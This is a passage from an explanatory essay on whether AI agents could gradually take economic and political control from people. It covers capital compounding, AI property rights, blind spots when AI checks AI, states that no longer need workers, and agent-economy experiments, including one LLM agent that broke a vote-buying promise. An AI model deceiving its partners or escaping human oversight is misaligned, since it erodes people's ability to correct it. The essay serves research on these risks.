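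Beren thinks owners who let even 1% of value go to newcomers will eventually lose their position. That's correct, but at 1% it would take a very long time. Suppose newcomers receive 1% of all new wealth, and existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they have. The original owners' share then halves only after the economy has doubled 100 times, which takes nearly four centuries even at the steel loop's growth rate of 20% a year. If newcomers receive half of all new wealth, the share halves after two doublings, which takes less than eight years at the same growth rate. Beren thinks newcomers probably get more than half today.

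However, human founders make most new fortunes today. Trammell and Patel expect this source of new fortunes to disappear when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". A duke couldn't own the industrialist who rented his land, but a shareholder can own an AI entrepreneur and collect everything it earns. Capital would therefore shift to AI agents only if they kept their profits, and Beren concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build such agents instead of obedient ones. He expects them to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from companies that slowly extend their agents' autonomy.

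Fees could make agents' wealth grow faster than people's, even without any new companies. If agents started with nothing, managed all human wealth for 1% of it each year, and otherwise earned and spent at the same rates as people, the human share would halve in 69 years. Competition should push such fees down to the cost of computing, because one copy of an agent can always undercut another. But it won't if clients can't tell a good agent from a bad one, which might be quite common when the agent knows far more than the client.

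In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell was less worried about access. He said private companies still made up well under 20% of the total value of American companies, and he expected the leading AI companies to go public before long. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thought the outcome depended on whether AI turned out like electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, or like social media, where the platforms kept them. If anybody can buy shares in whatever earns the higher returns, a permanent gap of 30 points looks hard to sustain, though a gap of a few points seems more plausible.

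### Who would save more?

Unlike people, AI agents have no retirement or children to spend on, so they have less reason to consume what they earn. In the steel loop, holdings grow 12.5% a year for owners who take a quarter of the steel and 20% for those who take none. At those rates, an agent that took none would go from owning 1% of the robots to owning half of them in about 70 years, if the other owners each took a quarter.

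An agent might not reinvest everything it earns, since one built to fund mathematics would spend money on that. Patel answered in the interview, much as Critch had, that firms and agents that put everything into growth will outgrow the rest, so the economy will come to reflect their preferences whatever the average agent wants. He added that some people already behave this way. Mark Zuckerberg could take his wealth out of Meta and spend it, but he mostly leaves it there to compound.

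Imas objected that people don't usually want wealth for its own sake, but for comfort and then admiration, which is why many tycoons ended up building libraries. He also expected that if the rich had enough capital, returns would fall and they would then spend more. Trammell replied that a few people do want to accumulate wealth without limit, and that the reason they haven't taken over the economy is that they died and their heirs or foundations spent the money.

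If Trammell is right, selection should also favor savers among humans. Suppose half of human wealth belongs to people who spend 6% of it a year and half to people who spend 1%, while agents spend nothing and everybody earns the same return. The average human spending rate starts at 3.5%. If it stayed there, the agents' share of all wealth would grow from 1% to half in 131 years. But the average falls towards 1% as the savers come to hold more of human wealth, so the agents need about 390 years. Over a long period, the split between agents and humans depends on how much the thriftiest of each spend.

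Those people would have to stay thrifty for generations, and agents may be better at that. Trammell and Patel note that an AI may be much easier to commit to a policy than a human is. They expect people to respond by using trusts to limit what their heirs can spend, and they expect a growing share of all income to go to foundations that spend slowly. American law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation earning 30% could obey and still grow by 25%. This brings back the problem in Alexander's argument. A trust that invests forever and pays out as little as possible has human beneficiaries on paper, but if an agent runs it, it behaves much like an agent that owns itself.

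An investor's share of wealth also depends on how much risk they take. The Kelly rule is a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. In practice, it means betting enough to grow fast but not enough to go bust. Trammell and Patel point out that, if everybody saves at the same rate and can buy the same things, investors who roughly follow the rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. People can follow it as well as agents can, provided they stick to it when they are nervous.

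### What people buy from one another

The equation left out wages, which people may still earn even after full automation. Imas expects a "relational sector" of goods and services that are worth more because a human is involved. A doctor might leave the paperwork to machines but still deliver the diagnosis in person. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes a business that is hiring more baristas per store and rolling back automation because hospitality matters to its customers.

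Imas also described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued it far more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human print's price dropped a lot and the AI print's price didn't change. He took this to mean that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. This is one experiment about art, and he said that much more research is needed.

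Money that one person pays another stays in human hands. If people spend 4% of their wealth a year and half of that goes to other people, only 2% leaves the human part of the economy. Agents with 1% of all capital would then need 230 years instead of 115 to own half of it.

But people will also want things that machines make, and Imas saw no reason why an autonomous AI would prefer to deal with humans. Patel concluded that the human economy would lose money to the machine economy and get little back. Trammell doubted that the share of people's spending that goes to other people would stay large in any case. He suggested that a medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, we invented other things to buy. If only a twentieth of people's spending goes to other people,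 the 115 years become 121.

### Richer with a smaller share

Human wealth grows whenever people earn more than they spend, whatever the agents do. Beren thinks almost everybody might live in great abundance while the human share shrinks towards zero. In the example of the self-running charities, people were almost eight times as rich by the time the charities owned half of all capital.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* drew a different lesson from the aristocracy, arguing that it was never a single class with one interest. He added that a gradual, peaceful decline in human power is much less troubling if we think AI agents deserve a say in the future, as our children do. Whether they deserve one is a moral question that we can't settle with arithmetic. But people would stay comfortable during such a decline only if they could buy what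 they need, and some of that can't be manufactured.

As factories make more robots, a buyer with a fixed sum to spend gets more of them. Land is limited, so each buyer's share depends on what everyone else bids. If people and agents spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, people in that example go from using 99% of the land to using half, even though they become almost eight times as rich. The same is true of energy when its supply is limited.

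Korinek describes a race between humans and machines for fixed resources such as land, and its effect on people depends on whether they own those resources. Landowners collect the rent and don't have to outbid anyone, so competition from machines makes them richer. Tenants and owners who sell early are worse off because they have to bid against machines for land. People could therefore lose most of the world's capital and still be secure if they kept enough land to live on, so average wealth is a poor guide to who would be safe.

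The squeeze may be a long way off. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of world income and see few signs of that share rising, though they expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. But even if the share stays at 5%, rents will grow with output, so a hundredfold rise in output would raise rents about a hundredfold. The median American house, at $411,000, is currently worth about 450 acres of Montana pasture. If land prices also rose a hundredfold and the price of the house stayed the same, the house would be worth about 4.5 acres.

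Growiec and colleagues think human and machine economies on one planet might come into open conflict over energy, land and minerals, unless the machines move into space. People's legal title to land would then be of use only if the AIs respected it.

### Would AIs leave human property alone?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would probably respect human property. His example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them. They don't, mainly because nobody would feel that their own property was safe afterwards. An AI considering taking human property would likewise have to consider whether its own might be taken next. The argument doesn't require AIs to like people or need their work. In a 2026 AXRP interview,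 *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he extended it to killing humans, which would also undermine the property system that the AIs value.

The argument is stronger when people own less. If people own 1% of everything, robbing them would make the AIs about 1% richer, so even a 2% chance of later losing everything would make it a bad bet. But if people own 90%, taking it would make the AIs ten times as rich. So AIs would be most tempted when they are already powerful but still poor. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that today's law, which gives AIs no property, puts both sides in a prisoner's dilemma where each does best by disabling the other. This is part of the case for AI property rights, but the same rights would give agents the initial share of capital that starts the compounding.

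Assadi names three conditions under which his argument fails. First, a single AI that overtook everybody within days would have no other AIs to worry about. He gives a software-driven explosion of that kind a 5–10% chance. Second, AIs that could coordinate perfectly wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. He doubts they could, since even rational parties hide information and break promises, and neural networks are too opaque for AIs to prove their intentions by showing each other their code. Third, AIs might settle on a rule that protects only AI property.

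That last possibility seems to me the most serious, and his historical cases don't rule it out. He observes that Amazon, though vastly more sophisticated, doesn't rob the man who sells ice cream on the beach. But both are subject to courts that neither controls. His clearest example of total expropriation is Tasmania in the 19th century, where the British settlers shared no legal system with the inhabitants and found no authority to negotiate with. He argues that the removal of the Cherokees, by contrast, was a costly mistake, because it made other tribes distrust American treaties and worsened later wars. He may be right, but white Americans kept the land and didn't conclude that their own farms were at risk. Owners can see another group's property taken without feeling threatened if the line between the two groups is clear enough.

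Assadi expects no such line, because he thinks AIs will join the economy gradually and work alongside people in the same organisations. His argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly they arrive. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory for Trammell and Patel to imagine that AI dominates everything while property law stays as it is.

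Property law can also change without collapsing. England's enclosures took common land from villagers through acts of Parliament and strengthened landowners' titles. The fear Assadi describes, that an AI's own property could be taken next, is a good reason for AIs not to abolish property. It protects people much less from a special tax on human landowners or a rule that idle land must go to whoever can use it best, and their safety from such measures depends on who writes the law.

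## Theory of control: could owners and governments still steer?

People could keep legal title to every factory and still have little say in what the factories do. Shareholders have faced a milder form of this problem for about a century. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that ownership and control had separated in large American companies. Shares were spread among thousands of people, and hardly anyone held enough to direct the managers, so the managers were in charge.

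Shareholders kept some power to correct managers, though. They can vote out the board, sue it, or sell their shares, which lowers the price and makes it cheaper for somebody else to buy the company and replace its managers. They don't need to understand the decisions they dislike, as long as they notice bad results and have somebody better to put in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

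AI agents could be harder to correct than managers even if the law doesn't change. An owner can replace a manager with one who has different habits, but the alternatives to an AI agent may all run on the same underlying model. For example, a saver who dislikes how an automated fund invests can move her money, but that won't help if every other fund invests the same way.

### Why owners hand over decisions

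In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues attribute the demand for agents to transaction costs, the costs of finding a seller, bargaining, writing a contract and making sure the other side keeps it. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who used these costs in 1937 to explain why companies exist. Agents could do much of this work very cheaply. They could collect quotes from many suppliers at once, or start bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

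Shahidi and colleagues expect people to let agents make decisions that are no better than their own, or even worse, if delegating saves enough effort. Suppose somebody needs four hours to choose an insurance policy and values an hour at $25. An agent that charges $1 is worth using even if the policy it picks is $90 worse. Somebody who delegated thirty such choices a year would lose $2,700 through worse purchases but still gain $270 overall, counting the value of the time saved. So widespread delegation isn't evidence that agents do what people want.

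The loss should be larger where preferences are hard to describe. A person selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, including some they can't put into words. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that agents must learn when to act and when to ask the owner. But every question takes up some of the time the owner was trying to save.

Control also depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or platform lends to its visitors. A borrowed agent may work better on that platform, but it may also steer customers towards products its owners want to sell. Some control over the decision would then pass from the customer to the platform's owners, who are presumably people.

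Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to rivals that delegate to AI and decide faster. They add that employers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they use people, but face few such requirements when they use AI. And once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes it harder to keep humans in that job.

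The strength of this pressure depends on what oversight costs and what it prevents. Suppose closely supervised companies grow by 5% a year and hands-off companies by 8%, and each group starts with half the market. The supervised companies still have a third of the market after 25 years and a fifth after 50. But if fraud and mistakes cost the hands-off companies more than three points of growth a year, the supervised companies grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually make better decisions as well as faster ones. That may be right, but then people would have good commercial reasons to trust the AI, at least with the company's own money.

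Sometimes everyone ends up worse off when everyone delegates to agents. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Each applicant gains by letting an agent send out tailored letters, but when all of them do it, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right person. An applicant who goes back to writing letters by hand doesn't fix this and probably gets fewer interviews.

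The change may at least come in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. During the first stage, the winning companies would still include people who could object to a decision.

### The time it takes to check

Owners could delegate safely if they could check the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the scarce resource, because computers make work cheaper but don't give people more hours. They give each task a cost to automate, c_A, and a cost to verify, c_H:

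c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

c_H = w × t / S

In the first formula, H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the company's private data. In the second, w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes for the result to show whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. The time t can be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture capital investment. Doubling computing power halves the cost in the first formula but doesn't change the cost in the second.

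Suppose an agent drafts a contract for $64 and a lawyer spends two hours checking it at $150 an hour. The checked contract costs $364, a little under six times as much as an unchecked one. After the agent's cost has halved six times, an unchecked contract costs $1 and a checked one $301. The lawyer's fee is now nearly all of the price, so anyone trying to save money will try to cut it first.

Catalini and colleagues sort all work by these two costs:

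| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents can do it cheaply** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Agents can't do it cheaply** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Their measure of danger is the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It can understate the problem because the two shares may cover different tasks. If agents can cheaply do 60 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to check 60, the gap is zero. But if only 30 tasks are in both groups, agents can cheaply do 30 tasks that people can't afford to check.

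Companies may use agents for those tasks anyway, because others pay for some of the mistakes. Say one unchecked contract in a hundred does $100,000 of damage, an average of $1,000 per contract. A $300 check that catches the bad ones is worthwhile. But if the company that drafts the contracts bears only a fifth of the damage, skipping the check saves it $300 and costs it an average of $200. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Hollow Economy", in which agents hit their measurable targets and output looks high while people get less and less of what they wanted. Liability law could change this calculation, and so could customers who refuse unchecked contracts.

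They also expect fewer people to be able to check agents' work. Senior lawyers learned to spot a bad contract by drafting contracts when they were young, and companies are automating that junior work. Whenever an expert corrects an agent, the correction becomes training data that helps to replace the expert. Losing these experts affects shutdowns as well as daily supervision. A company can switch its agents off for a month if it still employs people who remember how to work without them, but it may not be able to if it let those people go ten years ago.

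Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker tends to share the blind spots of the system it checks. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its jobs wrong. If an independent checker misses one error in ten, 0.5% of jobs go out with an error. If the checker is instead blind to half of the agent's errors and misses a tenth of the rest, 2.75% do, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't bring that below 2.5%. The arithmetic supports their warning, but the size of the problem depends on how many blind spots the two systems share, and a checker from a different developer might share far fewer.

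Other parts of Catalini and colleagues' argument are weaker. In their model, a check that becomes measurable, such as an automatic software test, counts as ordinary work rather than human verification, so verification is limited by human time partly by definition. They also claim that the value of agents' work stays "strictly capped" by people's capacity to verify, but their production function implies a weaker limit. It multiplies human judgement by measurable work, each raised to a power, so with equal weights a hundredfold increase in checked agent work makes effective labour ten times as large, even if human judgement stays the same. In that case, checking would slow growth but not stop it, unlike the essential human tasks in Growiec and colleagues' model.

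Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked more bluntly in issue 447 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, whether the paper was "theory slop", with economic theory included more for show than to support the argument. He thought parts of it read like AI-generated text, though he admitted that he couldn't know. The paper's acknowledgements thank four chatbots for execution and credit the human authors with intent and verification. Clark still agreed with the paper's main recommendation, that societies should invest in ways to check what agents do.

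People can check a lot without reading everything, even if the time a person needs to check AI's work is "fixed by biology", as the MIT Sloan press release *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) puts it. An auditor who reads 300 random contracts and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad, whether the company wrote ten thousand or ten million. The time needed depends on how rare an error the auditor is looking for. To rule out a fault that occurs once in a million contracts with the same confidence, the auditor would have to read about three million. Sampling therefore works well for checking routine quality but badly for catching rare disasters. It also fails if agents can tell which contracts the auditor will read, or if the auditor can't recognise a bad one.

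### A hundred layers

Even when every company checks its own suppliers, the economy as a whole could drift. This was Alexander's point in *Ascended Economy?* about a hundred layers of companies, each with aims slightly "skew" to those of the layer before. He gave no numbers. If each layer passes on 99% of what the one before it wanted, and the losses multiply, the amount that survives is

0.99^100 = 0.37

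or 37%. Half is already gone after 69 layers. If each layer passes on 99.9%, 90% survives all hundred. A difference too small to notice in any one company decides whether the last one mostly serves people.

But multiplying assumes that each layer's error is unrelated to the others. If we treat "skew" as an angle whose cosine measures how well two aims agree, 99% agreement means the aims are about 8 degrees apart. If every layer turned 8 degrees the same way, the eleventh layer's aim would be almost at a right angle to the first, and would have practically nothing to do with what the people at the start wanted. Errors might line up like this if every company favoured whatever was easiest to measure, such as this quarter's sales.

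Correction affects the result just as much. If somebody compares the work with people's original wishes at every tenth layer and fully corrects it, the figure never falls below 90%, however long the chain. Partial correction at every layer also helps. If each layer loses 1% and then repairs a tenth of the accumulated deviation, the figure settles at about 92%. If each layer repairs only a hundredth, the figure settles at about 50%.

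To correct in this way, a company has to know what people originally wanted. A robot maker will reject brittle steel, but it checks the steel against its own order, not against anybody's wish to get to soccer practice. Prices partly make up for this missing knowledge. If families stop buying cars, the car maker orders fewer batteries and the battery maker orders less lithium, and neither needs to know why. This works through a hundred layers as well as through three, as long as families at the end can stop buying. It doesn't affect a loop of companies that buy only from one another. Alexander's worry is therefore most serious for the part of the economy that has already stopped selling to people, where correction depends on owners and governments intervening.

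### When the state no longer needs workers

Governments can tax, regulate or close a company without understanding how it works. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing so on people's behalf. They think people steer institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly without trying, because the institutions can't function without them.

A state needs money from its people. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work. If half of all workers strike, it loses 40% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If it gets only 5% from work and the rest from AI companies, the same strike costs it 2.5%. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and officials, who use their own judgement in applying the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work too, and add that AI surveillance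 could let a state stop protests before they grow.

Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less influence over them. By contrast, the researchers argue, South Korea and Taiwan, both once autocratic, needed educated workers, and investing in them helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations.

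*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for taxes on AI use, repeats the comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi and Omani citizens are in fact fairly well off by world standards, though they still can't vote their rulers out. Their countries better illustrate how people could lose the power to correct their government and still live comfortably. Norway is a problem for the theory because it has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, so it may show that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them. It doesn't show that those institutions could survive if the state also stopped needing officials and soldiers.

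Pensioners are another difficulty. Most don't work or serve in the army, and they can't gain anything by striking, yet politicians in democracies court them eagerly because they vote, so votes evidently carry some power of their own. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old, and that no state has yet been able to do without both pensioners and workers. Their claim about such a state is therefore an extrapolation.

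The argument also needs an extra step if citizens keep legal title to the AI companies, because a tax on AI profits is then still a tax on citizens. But shareholders who are angry with the government can't stop production by withdrawing their effort, as workers can. They can threaten to move their capital abroad, which gives power to those who have a lot of it. A country where everybody owned a similar amount would be safer than one with a few large owners, but the state would still depend more on its citizens' property than on their cooperation.

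Redistribution doesn't solve this by itself. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people live comfortably, but they depend on the state while the state depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people have repaired their position in the economy by relying more on politics, which is also under strain. They also reject the hope that the economy, the state and culture will automatically keep one another in check, since influence can run in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to change both laws and public attitudes.

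The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of company for AI agents, accepts that such companies might come to control much of the economy. It argues that the remedy is political, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People do have these powers under current law, but the argument assumes that winning an election would still change what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues grant that elections might continue, but ask whether winning one would still change anything once politicians rely on AI to draft the laws and carry them out.

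In the online discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter gives a more technical answer, arguing that a "corrigible" AI, meaning one that lets its user correct it, would extend the user's abilities as a prosthetic leg does, instead of carrying the user around. With such a system, even an ordinary voter might understand a thousand-page bill. The commenter admits that corrigibility is still more of a concept than a plan. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that it would be enough, since society as a whole can drift out of human control while each system does what its own user asked. The job applications are a small example, since every agent there obeys its applicant perfectly. But applicants can agree to limit how many letters each may send, and agents that faithfully represented them would make that agreement easier to reach.

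### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this kind of account leaves out society. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to the next, and omit negative feedback, in which a loss provokes people to fight back. In their account, citizens look on as they lose influence over their institutions, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to new technology before.

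He overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes on AI and protest. They argue that companies would get around rules that cost them money, that careful countries would fall behind careless ones, and that an automated police force could contain unrest. However, they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be or how good the police would have to be to contain it, so he is right that they mostly assume the outcome of the conflict.

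Jedlička's historical cases don't settle the question either. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. He concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. But a writers' strike works because studios need scripts and can't yet get good enough ones elsewhere, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power.

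He also expects people to be on both sides. Employees and suppliers of AI companies would have good reason to defend the system that pays them. He imagines these "AI-loyalists" facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or their independence. If the loyalists won, some people would still control the economy, and the rest would have lost control to them rather than to machines.

Countries might also take different approaches. Jedlička points to Europe's stricter regulation and social protection, China's tight political control and America's lighter rules, and doubts that they lead to the single "global and permanent" loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. These differences do make it less likely that every country loses control at once, but citizens may not share in the control that remains. A ruling party that can halt an AI company at will can still correct course, even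 if its citizens have no say.

His most useful idea is that people can react to a technology before it arrives. In what he calls a "social singularity", the expectation of very powerful AI becomes strong enough to redirect how societies develop and govern it. The forecast could then turn out wrong because people acted on it, though he doesn't claim that this will happen. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, he writes, and things could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before people suddenly rebelled. He also warns against survivorship bias, since having adjusted to past inventions doesn't guarantee that societies will adjust to this one.

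The two accounts fit together better than the argument between them suggests, because both depend on timing. Suppose opposition grows in proportion to d, the share of work that machines have taken over, while people's power to disrupt the economy shrinks in proportion to 1 − d. The pressure they can exert is then

d × (1 − d)

which is zero at the start, when few people are angry, and zero at the end, when the angry people have nothing to withhold. It is greatest when machines do half of the work. If people see what is coming and opposition grows earlier, say with the square root of d, the peak comes when machines do a third of the work, and the pressure there is about one and a half times as great. Real politics is not this tidy, and votes may keep some force after strikes have lost theirs. But on either curve, the speed of automation matters a great deal. If machines go from doing 30% of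 the work to doing 70% in twenty years, a country that votes every four years holds about five elections in between. If it takes them two years, it may not hold any.

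## Experiments: what AI agents do when given money and a market

The theories of growth, ownership and control all rest on guesses about how AI agents would behave if they had money. Several groups have tested this by giving large language models (the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT) something to spend and someone to deal with. To take economic growth out of human control, agents would have to build up wealth, trade with each other even when nobody makes them, and drift away from what people asked for. The experiments offer some evidence on each.

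### Six agents and a supply of energy

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tried to give agents an economy without telling them how to behave in it. The standard prompt included an instruction to survive, but no advice to trade, cooperate or compete. Each simulated world has six identical agents and lasts up to 25 days. Every agent starts with 38 units of "energy", loses 3 a day plus 0.08 each time it calls its language model, and is permanently removed at zero. New energy comes only from solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three appear each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checks the answers. Agents can also send messages, vote, stand for office and give one another energy.

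In a trial world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and elected leaders, who chose packs of supplies for the group, but no agent gave another any energy. Zhang and Shang then ran 24 worlds with puzzles, half on OpenAI's GPT models and half on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents made 86 transfers, though two of the worlds had none. About a third of the transfers rescued an agent that didn't have enough energy for the next day's charge, and 18 were loans that the borrower repaid within a day.

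So the agents did deal with each other when they didn't have to, but they didn't get rich. The 72 agents in those worlds started with a total of 2,736 units and earned 944 more, but used up nearly everything on daily charges and model calls, which came to about 3,840. An agent lasted 11 days on average, compared with 12 if it had done nothing.

The puzzles offered enough energy to prevent the collapse. Six agents using energy at the observed rate needed about 29 units a day, and the hardest puzzle alone gave 34. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles, and the total reward implies that at least 54 of those were the easiest kind. In von Neumann's terms, the processes available to them were unproductive. Better puzzle-solvers might well have kept the same world going, so the collapse is stronger evidence about the models' skill than about economies of agents in general.

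Power to assign work mattered more than the small gifts. In half of the main worlds, the winner of an election assigned the puzzles, while in the other half agents held the same elections but a program assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for access to puzzles and one for energy. Inequality was 0.085 higher where the winner assigned the puzzles, and only 10 of the 400 possible ways of labelling the worlds would give a gap that large. Elected agents gave themselves more of the work, but they also left puzzles unassigned on fewer days than the program did, and the longest time any agent went without work was a day and a half shorter.

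One agent, A5, offered another, A4, one of the three puzzles and first pick of the category in return for its vote. A5 won but gave the puzzles to three other agents. It later admitted to A4, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Cases this clear were rare. A search for promise-like wording returned 169 candidates, but Zhang and Shang found that the search also picked up requests and hypotheticals. They counted a promise as broken only if the records showed that the agent had won, controlled the work and withheld it. This precaution is useful because language models can talk about loans and treaties without acting on them.

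In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. Yet they still held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of access to puzzles, although they no longer needed the energy that puzzles would earn them. Removing the instruction to survive, by contrast, made little difference to how often agents kept each other from running out of energy.

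This behavior may reflect a drive to control resources, or the agents may be imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, in which people campaign for office and compete for jobs, so an agent placed in a world with elections may do the same. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference might not matter much for the machine economy, as long as agents that handle real money still behave this way.

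Other experiments require agents to trade, so they don't test whether agents would choose to. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market, agents receive tasks they can't do themselves and must hire another agent through sealed bids. This design is useful for studying who ends up with the work and the money.

### Shopping for people

Most agents that trade today do so for somebody else. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace that Microsoft built for this case. Some agents represent customers, who might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, and others represent the restaurants. The customer's agent searches, asks questions, receives offers and pays. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and a second dataset replaces the restaurants with building contractors.

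The score for a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $20, then, an agent that finds it for $18 at the right kind of restaurant scores $22. If the restaurant turns out to have no outdoor seating, it scores minus $18.

When agents saw the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, though still better than a shopper who knew every price but nothing about the amenities. A smaller open model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much or stopped before paying.

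When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to do little reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few of the hundred. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable restaurants clutter an agent's working memory and bring in poor offers early. All the models favoured the first proposal so strongly that a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality.

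The outcome departed from what customers wanted in one consistent direction, even though no agent in this experiment kept any money or worked against its customer. If most shoppers use agents with the same habit, a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by improving its food. This is the unfavourable version of Alexander's hundred layers, in which small errors add up instead of cancelling out. A marketplace could probably fix much of it by holding all offers until a deadline, and the models tested are now a year old. But someone has to notice the bias first, and customers who get an acceptable meal have no particular reason to look for it.

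### Bargaining for colleagues

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar trial with real belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let Claude buy and sell for them. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. Each had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and swapped them.

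One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. But people were satisfied overall, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

Four markets ran side by side, and people honoured the deals made in one of them. In two of the others, each participant's agent was randomly chosen, with equal odds, to be either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer's agent for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and for $65 when Opus was.

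If households put a tenth of their wealth through such bargains each year and lost an eighth of the price to better agents every time, they would lose about 1.25% of their wealth a year. That is slightly more than the 1% management fee that, in the earlier example, halved the human share of capital in 69 years. Actual losses would probably be smaller, because most of what people buy has a fixed price, unlike used bicycles. The losses would also reduce the human share only if the agents kept the gains, and in this trial the gains went to a human colleague.

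Clients in this trial apparently couldn't tell a good agent from a bad one, so competition between agents wouldn't have protected them. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. A sample this small could also hide a real but modest preference. Still, those 28 people could compare the two results side by side, which real customers can almost never do.

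Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more, but nearly all of that was because they had asked for higher prices in the interview. If this holds generally, a person's instructions affect the outcome less than the choice of model, and some control passes from the customer to whoever decides which model the customer gets. Anthropic notes, however, that in work by Alex Imas and two colleagues, people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

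Only one agent in the trial bought anything for itself. Its user, an employee named Mikaela, had told it to get itself a present for under $5, and it paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in the office "on behalf of Claude". By the definitions used so far, Claude has neither legal title to the balls nor practical control of them.

### A year with a vending machine

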